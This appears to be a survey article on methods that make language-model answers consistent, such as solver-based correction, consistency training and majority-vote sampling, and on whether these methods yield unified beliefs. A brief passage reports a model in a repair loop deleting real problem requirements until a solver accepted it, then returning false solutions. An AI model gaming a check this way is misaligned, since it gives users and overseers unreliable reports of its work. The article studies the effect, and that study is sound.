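# Methods that enforce belief consistency in language models, and whether they produce unified beliefs

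## What does it mean for a language model's answers to be consistent?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. Their answers sometimes contradict each other. For example, a model can answer that a swallow is a bird and, one question later, that a swallow has gills. No bird has gills, so at least one of the answers is wrong. Researchers have developed several methods for reducing these contradictions. Whether the methods also give a model a single, settled belief about a topic is a separate, harder question.

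The example of the swallow with gills comes from *BeliefBank* (2021), by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues. Their question-answering model wrongly answered that a swallow has gills when they asked only that question, but answered correctly when they put its own earlier answer, that a swallow is not a fish, before the question.

Such a split is possible because of how a model arrives at an answer. It reads the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

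$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model might assign "yes" a probability of 0.97 when asked "Is a swallow a bird?" and 0.6 when asked "Does a swallow have gills?" The calculation doesn't compare the two distributions. If the questions are asked in separate conversations, the model computes the second answer with no record of the first.

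Ordinary training does not compare a model's answers with each other either. In supervised training, developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good answer and adjust the weights to raise $\sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Each pair adds its own term to the sum, and no term depends on how two answers relate. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually rewards each answer separately too. It grants that consistency can still emerge if the training data are broad enough. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the data leave out. A sentence about drink-driving may teach a model that "alcohol" is likely after "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but it does not train the model to make "alcohol" unlikely when the "not" is removed.

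In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They then rewrote every training sentence with a new answer, without ever stating that the old one was now false, and continued training. The models gave the new cure when asked to name it, but accepted both the new and the old when asked to judge candidates.

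### The consistency relations

A consistency relation is a rule for how the answers to two or more questions must fit together. Researchers test it with probe questions, which they ask a model to find out what it treats as true. Most of the research concerns six relations.

| Relation | What must hold | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question receive the same answer | "Yes" to "Are eagles birds?", "no" to "Is an eagle a type of bird?" |
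| Negation | A statement and its denial receive opposite answers | "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "yes" to "Is it false that cats are mammals?" |
| Implication | Whoever accepts the condition accepts what follows from it | "Yes" to "Is a golden retriever a dog?", "no" to "Is it a mammal?" |
| Mutual exclusion | At most one of several incompatible statements receives a "yes" | "Yes" to both "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris in Germany?" |
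| Probabilities that sum correctly | The probabilities of separate cases add up to the probability of their union | 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the parts, 0.8167 for the whole |
| Producing and judging | A model accepts the answers that it produces | The model names London as the capital of France, then rejects London when asked to check it |

Models often fail to stay consistent across paraphrases, although this looks like the easiest of these kinds of consistency to satisfy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, mostly from the GPT and Qwen families, on sets of reworded questions. They switched off random sampling so that only the wording could change the answer. Average accuracy rarely moved by more than five percentage points, yet up to 47% of the sets, depending on the model and the benchmark, contained conflicting results. One small Qwen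 model scored 16.9% on a set of factual questions with the original wordings, and 16.9% again when the researchers took the most common result across paraphrases, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Average accuracy stays the same when gains and losses cancel out, or when one kind of failure replaces another.

Negation also applies to open questions, where it rules out the original answer. "Madrid" cannot answer both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on such pairs, counting only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. The models repeated that answer under negation in 37–71% of those cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. A person might take the negated question for a typo, although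 the researchers kept only questions they judged grammatical and unambiguous. Odd phrasing less easily explains why the open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If a model used the fact about Madrid to rule Madrid out, greater confidence should make it repeat the answer less often.

Counting how many implication and mutual exclusion rules a model satisfies is misleading, because some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. Of the four ways to assign true and false to two statements, three satisfy "if P then Q", but only two satisfy "exactly one of P and Q". Richardson and colleagues therefore measured how often a model's token probabilities support a rule better than coin flips would. They tested twelve pre-trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, which beat chance on only 16–23% of the negation examples. On the rule that a place lies in one country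 and not another, the largest Gemma model beat chance on 24% of examples and the largest Qwen model on 13%.

Their implication scores fell as models grew, from 80% for the smallest Gemma model to 45% for the largest. Larger models assigned relatively more probability to the specific fact (a golden retriever is a dog) than to the broader one (it is a mammal), although the broader fact must be at least as probable as the specific fact that implies it. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The pattern may partly reflect how people write, since people rarely describe a golden retriever as a mammal.

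When a model states probabilities, its consistency can be tested exactly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall within certain ranges, and the figures in the table come from their paper, *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Two adjoining ranges received 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but the combined range received 0.8167. A gambler who can bet at those prices could buy a third of a unit on each narrow range, sell a third of a unit on the wide one, and gain about 0.011 whatever the stock does. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution could have produced them all.

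Current frontier models pass the simplest sum checks almost everywhere. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set a harder one, the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In one version, $X$ is a claim and $z$ is whether the source that reported it is careful or careless. The model must judge the source from its track record, and it estimates each quantity in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the values that their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger mismatches that persisted across three wordings of the question. Averaging repeated answers removes noise, but it would not remove these stable contradictions.

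Producing and judging is the relation that needs the most care to state. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a good judge accepts both with near certainty. A good answerer will still name helium far more often, because the correct answers compete for probability and helium is the commoner word. The two sets of scores therefore should not match directly. Under an idealised model of a rational speaker, Rodriguez and colleagues derive

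$$\text{odds of judging } y \text{ correct} = r \cdot \frac{G(y)}{W(y)}$$

where the odds are the probability of judging $y$ correct divided by the probability of judging it incorrect, $G(y)$ is the probability of producing $y$ in response to the question, and $W(y)$ is the probability of producing it in response to a request for a wrong answer. The factor $r$ is close to 1 if a word's commonness does not depend on whether it is correct. Suppose helium has $G = 0.5$ and $W = 0.005$, and oganesson has 0.001 and 0.00001. Both ratios equal 100, so the judge should give both answers the same odds, although the speaker favours helium 500 to 1.

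### The violation rate

To turn a set of relations into a single number, Kassner and colleagues use a measure from a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues. They write each relation as a rule with a condition and a conclusion, and compute

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of violated rules}}{\text{number of rules whose condition the model accepts}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \tau$$

The denominator leaves out rules whose conditions aren't met by the model's answers, since the model satisfies those rules automatically. Suppose we ask a model whether a swallow is a bird (it answers yes), has wings (yes), lays eggs (yes), is a fish (no), and has gills (yes).

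| Rule | Condition accepted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| If it is a bird, it has wings | Yes | Satisfied |
| If it is a bird, it lays eggs | Yes | Satisfied |
| If it is a bird, it is not a fish | Yes | Satisfied |
| If it is a bird, it has no gills | Yes | Violated |
| If it is a fish, it has gills | No | Does not apply |

Four rules apply and the model violates one, so $\tau = 1/4$ and consistency is 75%.

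A second model might answer that a swallow is not a bird, has no wings, lays eggs, is a fish and has gills. Only the last rule applies, and the model satisfies it. Its consistency is therefore 100%, although four of its five answers are false. The first model scored lower with four of five answers right. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about forecasts with the example of someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, who is perfectly coherent.

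A model can also reach high agreement trivially, which is known as collapse. The standard case is a model that gives the same answer to every question. Refusing to answer can also produce high agreement. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) asks models to argue opposite sides of public controversies and scores whether their stance stays the same. A model that declines both requests gets full marks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top-scoring chat model in the paper, declined both requests in 15% of the pairs.

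A model can be highly accurate without being consistent. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logical reformulations. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families, while o4-mini did so in 96.9%. This score depends on correctness as well as consistency, because a family fails if any answer in it is wrong. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions would be consistent but still fail. GPT-5.4 gave that answer more often when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, and wrongly gave it to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some".

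Contradiction is still useful evidence of error, because two answers that contradict each other cannot both be right. Across the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent forecasters were generally more accurate. Potash found the same link within each model, where answers that conflicted more with the model's other answers tended to be further from the truth. Part of that link is arithmetic, since two estimates far apart cannot both be close to the true value.

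### Consistency as a training objective

Pres and colleagues put all these relations into one form. Take a group of related inputs $x_{1:n}$ and the model's outputs $y_{1:n}$. A function $\phi$ scores the whole group jointly, with higher scores for outputs that fit together better, and the aim is to raise its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n} \sim p_\theta}\left[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\right]$$

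In the simplest version, $\phi$ is 0 when the answers satisfy the relation and −1 when they violate it, so an expected score of −0.2 means the model's answers violate it one time in five.

On its own this objective invites collapse. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score a perfect 0 on paraphrase. Pres and colleagues therefore combine it with an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, written here so that higher is better. The ordinary objective penalises the all-yes model, because the training data include questions whose right answer is "no". A hard constraint admits only models that never break the relation and picks the best of them:

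$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi] = 0$$

A soft penalty lets the model break the relation at a price:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily violations count relative to $\mathcal{L}$. Suppose a change to the weights cuts violations from 20% to 10% but lowers $\mathcal{L}$ by 0.3. The change is worthwhile only if $\lambda \times 0.1$ exceeds 0.3, so $\lambda$ must be greater than 3. Developers can apply a soft penalty through reinforcement learning, using $\phi$ as the reward. Hard constraints suit gradient training poorly, so in practice people enforce them while the model is answering, for instance by discarding answers that break the rule.

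One objection is that somebody still has to write $\phi$ and collect the groups of related inputs, so the difficulty has only moved. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. This reply is reasonable for paraphrases but weaker for long chains of implication, where the checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Richardson and colleagues give another reason to keep the ordinary objective. A rule about how answers relate carries less information than the answers themselves. A training sentence specifies every one of its words, whereas an implication between two statements rules out only one of the four combinations of truth values.

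The word "self-consistency" has three uses in this literature. Pres and colleagues use it for agreement across inputs, as in the formulas above. They also use it for agreement between a model's behaviour and its own description of that behaviour. For example, a model that answers that it would refuse a certain request should refuse that request when it receives it. The oldest use comes from a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, which draws several answers to one question and keeps the most frequent. "Self-consistency sampling" is the clearer name for that method, since it only compares answers to the same question.

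### Surface agreement and a unified belief state

Suppose a developer corrects the swallow model until it satisfies all five rules. Someone then asks the model whether a swallow can breathe under water, or asks it to plan housing for a pet shop's new arrivals. If the model answers "yes", or assigns the swallow to an aquarium, the correction produced surface agreement. The answers fit together on the questions enforced or tested, but they have no common source that would make other answers fit too. A unified belief state, by contrast, is one stored or functional commitment that governs answers, inferences and actions across contexts, including untested ones. Such a commitment could be false, in which case the model would make the same error in all of those contexts.

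A consistency score alone cannot distinguish the two. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs. They also note that the incoherence they measure cannot fall as they add events to the list, so a model with a perfect score on fourteen questions could still prove incoherent on adding a fifteenth. When they added questions linking two stocks to questions about each stock alone, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024 per unit staked, slightly more than the average profit in their basic single-stock test.

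Inconsistent answers also do not prove that a model lacks a consistent belief. Faghih and colleagues found that models that failed a question as first worded often answered at least one paraphrase correctly, and they conclude that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. Rodriguez and colleagues, however, state flatly that language models lack an internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem.

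One argument is that enforcing consistency could eventually produce unified beliefs. A model can satisfy a few rules with separate fixes, but as the rules multiply, one shared representation becomes a more efficient way to satisfy them all. Pres and colleagues make this argument about how a model represents itself, though they note that consistent behaviour does not strictly require a shared representation. They also hope that training on some relations will carry over to others, as training on some instructions taught models to follow new ones. Testing these predictions requires questions that training did not cover and an account of what would count as a belief.

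The methods differ in where they act. Constraint-based correction acts on recorded answers: a solver changes them so that they break as few weighted rules as possible, as in BeliefBank. Self-consistency sampling acts while the model is answering, by drawing several answers and taking a vote. Cross-examination also acts at this stage, by asking further questions, or the same question in other contexts, and checking whether the answers conflict. Consistency fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that its answers to related inputs agree. Cue-invariance training is a special case where the inputs differ only in an irrelevant cue, such as the user's stated opinion. Only these two training methods can alter how the model answers in a new conversation when used on its own, because the others leave its weights unchanged.

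## How can a solver remove contradictions without retraining the model?

In constraint-based correction, a program sends the model a batch of questions and stores each answer with the model's confidence in it. A solver, which is search software and not a language model, then corrects the stored answers.

### Weighted MaxSAT

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to find truth values that make every formula in a list true. If a model has contradicted itself, no truth values can match all of its answers and satisfy all of the rules. The solver therefore works on a variant called weighted partial MaxSAT, which *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes. A solution must satisfy every hard formula. It can violate soft formulas, but each violation adds a penalty, and the solver looks for the truth values with the lowest total penalty.

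The model's answers enter the problem as soft formulas, alongside the rules. If $a_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $w_i$ its confidence and $c_j$ the weight of rule $j$, then a set of truth values $v$ costs

$$\text{cost}(v) = \sum_i w_i\,[v_i \neq a_i] + \sum_j c_j\,[v \text{ breaks rule } j]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.9), whether it is a fish (0.6) and whether it has gills (0.5). Two rules, with illustrative weights, are that no bird is a fish (1.5) and that anything with gills is a fish (0.8).

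| Answers the solver denies | Penalty for denied answers | Penalty for broken rules | Total | Total after adding "feathers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bird | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** | 1.7 |
| Fish | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fish and gills | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | **1.1** |

The four remaining combinations have penalties of at least 1.4, so the solver denies "bird". The corrected record describes a fish with gills that is not a bird. It breaks no rule, but all three entries are wrong. The model's original answer about "bird" was right, and it was the answer the model was most confident in. Denying "fish" alone breaks the rule about gills, so to keep "bird" the solver would have to deny both wrong answers, which together weigh more than "bird".

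Suppose we also ask the model whether a swallow has feathers. It answers "yes" with confidence 0.9, and we add the rule that anything with feathers is a bird (0.8). Denying "bird" now breaks this rule too, which raises the total penalty to 1.7. The penalty for denying "fish" and "gills" is still 1.1, so the solver correctly denies those instead. The model is the same in both cases, but the record lists the swallow as a bird only if somebody asked about feathers.

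### BeliefBank

Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank on this scheme in 2021, using Macaw, a question-answering model much smaller than today's chat assistants. They asked it about 85 animals and plants, and drew 2,612 rules from two public databases of everyday facts and word meanings. Of these, 1,836 were implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and the rest ruled out belonging to two particular categories at once. They also added weaker rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail". Without these, the solver could satisfy every implication by marking everything false, which is a form of collapse.

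The questions arrived in ten batches, and after each batch the solver rechecked all the answers so far. Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts. Macaw's own answers scored 69.3, and the solver raised this to 85.8. Adding feedback, which places relevant earlier answers before each new question, brought the score to 86.6. Consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0% with the solver alone and to 97.0% with feedback added.

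More questions made the corrections better, as in the feathers example. After the first batch, the solver's record scored 72.3, only about three points above the raw answers. Its score then rose with every batch, while the raw answers stayed between 69 and 70.

Two features of the experiment favoured the solver. First, nearly all of Macaw's errors were false statements that it accepted, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules that exclude one category from another are well suited to correcting this kind of error. Second, the researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels by applying the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforced, which makes an increase in accuracy less surprising.

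The solver also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the record also included the claims that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked these to cats. The combined penalty for breaking the weak rules was larger than the penalty for breaking the strong rule that a rat is not a feline, so the solver changed the entry to "a rat is a cat". Feedback could also spread errors. After Macaw wrongly answered in an early batch that a poodle is not a mammal, the program placed that answer before a later question, and Macaw then answered that a poodle is not a dog.

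### Rules from a second model, or from the model itself

Collecting rules by hand is slow, and BeliefBank's covered little beyond animals and plants. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced them with a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, takes several candidate answers to each question from the main model, has the classifier compare them in pairs, and uses a MaxSAT solver to pick one answer per question. A combination of answers receives the score

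$$\prod_{\text{chosen answers}} \frac{p}{1-p} \;\times \prod_{\text{broken relations}} (1-q)$$

where $p$ is the main model's probability for an answer and $q$ is the classifier's confidence in a relation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of penalties, as MaxSAT requires. A tuned setting, left out here, shifts weight between the two models.

In one of their examples, the main model ranks Tbilisi as the most likely capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 for Georgia, and the classifier is 95% confident that the two Tbilisi answers contradict each other. The score for choosing Tbilisi twice is the odds of each answer times the 5% chance that they are compatible, 1.5 × 9 × 0.05, or about 0.7. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan scores 0.67 × 9, or about 6. The solver therefore picks Kabul, using the model's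 more confident answer about Georgia to correct its less confident one about Afghanistan.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. (BeliefBank's starting F1 was 69.3, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.) When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver the hand-collected rules instead, consistency rose to 93.4%, but F1 reached only 86.2. They suggest that discarding relations the classifier was unsure of worked better than rigidly following a fixed list.

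ConCoRD can also take in new information. When the researchers supplied a sentence stating that Melbourne was Australia's first capital and required the solver to treat it as true, the system's answer changed from Canberra to Melbourne, with no change to the model's weights. On 2,713 search-engine questions, adding such sentences raised the largest model's F1 only slightly, from 33.2 to 35.1. ConCoRD's performance also depends on the classifier, and none that the researchers tried was best on every task.

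*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) obtains the rules from the model being corrected. Its system, REFLEX, prompts the model to explain why each candidate answer might be true. It then checks whether the model accepts each statement in the explanation, and whether the model accepts that those statements together imply the answer. It repeats this for the supporting statements and adds the negation of each one, which produces a graph of over 350 statements per question. In one example, the model accepted both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, and was more confident about spiders. The graph linked the giraffe answer to two other statements the model accepted, that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give live birth. It also included the statement that spiders do not give live birth, which the model accepted too. The solver kept the belief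 that giraffes give live birth and rejected the belief that spiders do.

On three sets of multiple-choice questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%, but accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. BeliefBank's rules added outside information about animals, whereas REFLEX's rules came from the model itself. When a model's false statements support each other, a solver that has only that model's statements and rules may keep the false ones. The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, and in about 30% of them the graph lacked an important rule. For example, REFLEX answered that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung, because no rule mentioned the second lung. In about another 30%, the solver kept false statements in which the model had high confidence. The model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas always provide fresh water, but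 it had high confidence that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct answer.

REFLEX builds a new graph for each question, so its answers to two separate questions can still contradict each other. The researchers left building a persistent graph to future work.

### Solver-guided repair of case files

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) used a solver to keep a model consistent across several questions about the same premises. They wrote 390 case files, each a set of facts and rules about a situation such as a meeting schedule, an access policy or an investigation. Each file has sets of about five related questions. For each question, the model must label a proposed statement "entailed", "contradicted" or, if the premises don't settle it, "unknown".

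The system checks each answer as it arrives:

1. **Extraction.** The model translates its answer into a logical formula, which the researchers call a commitment. "Entailed" commits it to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" adds nothing.
2. **Checking.** A solver tests whether the case file and all commitments so far can be true together. With $\phi(P)$ for the case file's premises and $\psi_i$ for the commitment from answer $i$, it tests whether any truth values satisfy
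$$B_t = \phi(P) \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_t$$
3. **Finding the conflict.** If none do, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the commitments that already conflicts with the premises.
4. **Repair.** The model sees the core and proposes a revision, which the solver checks. After two failed attempts, the system drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

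For example, a model might answer that meetings A and B can overlap, and later that overlapping meetings never exceed the room's capacity. If the two groups together exceed that capacity, the solver finds that the answers cannot both be true. The system can then change the first answer to "unknown".

This procedure picks the repair that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments. If several repairs tie, it picks one that leaves the current answer unchanged. Unlike BeliefBank, it does not weigh answers by confidence. An early mistake can therefore survive if a later, correct answer can be changed instead, so the final record may depend on the order of the questions.

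The main results for the model DeepSeek-R1 were as follows. Time is relative to answering directly.

| Method | Accuracy per question | Sets free of contradiction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning before each answer | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

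Voting produced slightly more accurate answers than the solver but took more computation, and over a third of its answer sets still contained a contradiction because it decides each question separately. Across five models, checking and repair raised the average share of contradiction-free sets from 0.52 to 0.91 and accuracy from 0.77 to 0.81. Checking alone accounted for most of the gain in contradiction-free sets, raising their share to 0.84. Asking the model to try again raised it to 0.88, and showing it the core raised it to 0.91.

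A solver can easily collapse into overusing the "unknown" label, but Salla and colleagues report that this did not happen, because the share of "unknown" answers barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In a separate run on DeepSeek-R1, checking alone, which changes conflicting answers to "unknown", made another 30% of the sets consistent. Each set has about five questions, so changing even one answer in each of those sets should raise the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points. The reported rise was one point, from 18% to 19%.

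The solver's guarantee also covers only the formulas, not the sentences they came from. By the researchers' count, 91–95% of the extracted commitments were accurate, depending on the type of case file. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tested translation more directly on 77 problems, such as colouring maps, seating guests and drawing up rosters. A Gemma model translated six of the seven problem types faithfully, but it failed on every roster problem at the first attempt, and repair fixed only a third of them. The same model handled 98.7% of the problems correctly when it reasoned in words without a solver, compared with 89.6% for the best solver version. Sarkar concludes that the solver's advantage is a guarantee about the answers it returns, not higher accuracy.

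He also found that repair can make a model less reliable. Fourteen of the problems had no solution. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered these directly, it gave no false solutions. When a repair loop reported only that the model's program had no solution, the model deleted genuine requirements until the solver found one, and it returned false solutions to 11 of the 14 problems. When the loop instead listed the smallest set of conflicting requirements, the model returned a false solution to one. The first loop accepted any change that removed the contradiction, even if it misstated the problem. With the list, the model could check each conflicting requirement against the text and conclude that the problem was impossible.

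### Repair when a language model judges consistency

Many claims are hard to translate into formal logic. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) still looks for the smallest repair, but uses a language model instead of logic to check whether a group of claims can all be true. Its system, QXR, is designed for claims gathered from several documents, but the same procedure could run on a model's own answers.

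Judging whole groups of claims can catch contradictions that ConCoRD misses because it compares claims in pairs. For example, any two of the claims "Anna is older than Ben," "Ben is older than Carla," and "Carla is older than Anna" can be true together, but all three cannot.

QXR finds such conflicts by splitting an inconsistent set in half. If the judge finds one half inconsistent by itself, the search continues there. If both halves pass, the conflict must include claims from each, so the program holds one half fixed while it narrows down the other. The search ends with a minimal conflict, meaning that removing any one claim makes it consistent. Finding a conflict of $k$ claims among $N$ takes on the order of $k \log N$ judgements if the judge makes no mistakes. The program then deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from every conflict it has found, and repeats the process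 until the judge finds no more conflicts. This resembles MaxSAT with the same penalty for every claim and no rules written in advance.

The researchers compared QXR with asking a model for the largest consistent subset in one step. Models asked this way tended to delete too much. On groups of about 30 claims based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the valid claims when asked directly and 96% with QXR. But on a second collection with simpler conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better when asked directly.

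QXR has no general way to tell which side of a contradiction is true. If deleting either of two conflicting claims restores consistency with the same penalty, QXR rates both repairs equally, and He and colleagues' scoring accepts either. They warn against equating consistency with truth, since a repair may remove valid evidence or a minority view. They suggest giving claims from reliable sources a higher deletion penalty, which would bring back weights like BeliefBank's.

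### Does the model or the system hold the belief?

Kassner and colleagues say BeliefBank gives a system a clearer notion of belief, and they attribute the beliefs to the whole system, which includes Macaw. Whether that description fits depends on the definition of belief. Kassner and colleagues expect a believer to answer paraphrases consistently and get implications right. The REFLEX paper uses a weaker definition, by which a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. By that standard, the uncorrected model already has beliefs, some of them contradictory, and the solver only makes them more consistent.

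Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a philosophical case for looking at the whole system. He argues that it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare model, which predicts the next words, but that the idea of the whole system having beliefs at least makes sense. He still doubts that a simple question-answering program qualifies, because a believer must be able to update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that his point concerns when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that it becomes more appropriate as developers add abilities such as seeing, running code and acting.

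BeliefBank's solver does not meet this requirement, because it revises an entry when it conflicts with other entries, never in response to observations of what the entry describes. ConCoRD came closer when it changed its answer to Melbourne, but the researchers had selected the sentence and set the solver to treat it as true.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers a second argument for the whole system. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook, which he consults as other people do their memory. The philosopher Brie Gertler explains that the argument aims to show that particular beliefs can lie outside a person's brain. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four conditions that the notebook meets. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily access the information, he automatically endorses what he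 reads, and the information is there because he endorsed it in the past.

If Macaw takes Otto's place, BeliefBank's record fails the last two conditions. When Kassner and colleagues used feedback without the solver, they showed Macaw three stored answers before each new question, choosing relevant ones where possible. Macaw's answers still broke 19% of the applicable rules, so reading an entry did not reliably lead the model to follow it. Macaw had also answered that a rat is not a cat before the solver overruled it, so it had never endorsed the entry "a rat is a cat". The analogy works better if we treat the whole program as the believer, because the solver's decision can then count as the endorsement. But Otto already had beliefs before he had a notebook, and the program is not a believer until the record and solver are in place.

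Some newer systems give a written record more control over what an agent does. *ABBEL* (2025) agents replace their history of observations with a written summary of what they have found out, and choose each action from that summary alone. An entry in the summary acts partly like a belief, because changing it can change the action. Errors in the summary carry forward for the same reason. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a new note in an agent's memory as provisional until it passes a check. If the system later withdraws the note, it also repairs the records derived from it. *PACMI* (2026) traces this kind of bookkeeping to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its reasons failed.

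Macaw's weights never changed, so without the record and the solver it would give its original answers. This shows that the corrected beliefs were not Macaw's. The whole system could still have held them, just as Otto has beliefs that he would lose if he lost his notebook. Connecting the same model to two different records would produce two systems that disagree about rats, even though their weights are identical.

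Without the record, a current model would still have dispositions that could count as beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough for descriptions of their beliefs to predict what they do, which was less true of early models. A system built on such a model could therefore contain two candidates for its belief about a topic, one in the record and one in the model's dispositions. When they disagree, the better candidate is the one that determines what the system does. If a program looks up answers in the record, it will use the recorded answer for any question already there. The model will handle rewordings that the program doesn't recognise and planning tasks that don't use the record.

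By this standard, a BeliefBank-style system has a common source for the statements in its record, but not a unified belief state that extends to untested questions. The corrections would outlast the record only if they changed the model's weights. The REFLEX paper suggests using the solver's corrections to fine-tune or directly edit the model, but does not test either method.

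## What does a majority vote over many sampled answers establish?

A solver needs rules that link one question to another. Self-consistency sampling needs only one question, which the model answers many times. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in the preprint *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
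2. Generate several responses, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so that the lines of reasoning differ.
3. Ignore the reasoning, count the final answers and return the most frequent one.

The method enforces only one kind of consistency, agreement between repeated answers to the same question. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Wang and colleagues reported large gains on all four models they tried, but those models were much weaker than today's. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that on newer models the gains level off early and accuracy sometimes falls with many samples.

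### Five samples and two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$. A vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are. By the binomial formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for any number of samples, this happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$, the probabilities of getting exactly three, four and five right samples out of five are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. For $p = 0.4$, the vote is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single sample.

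| Samples | Vote right if $p = 0.6$ | Vote right if $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

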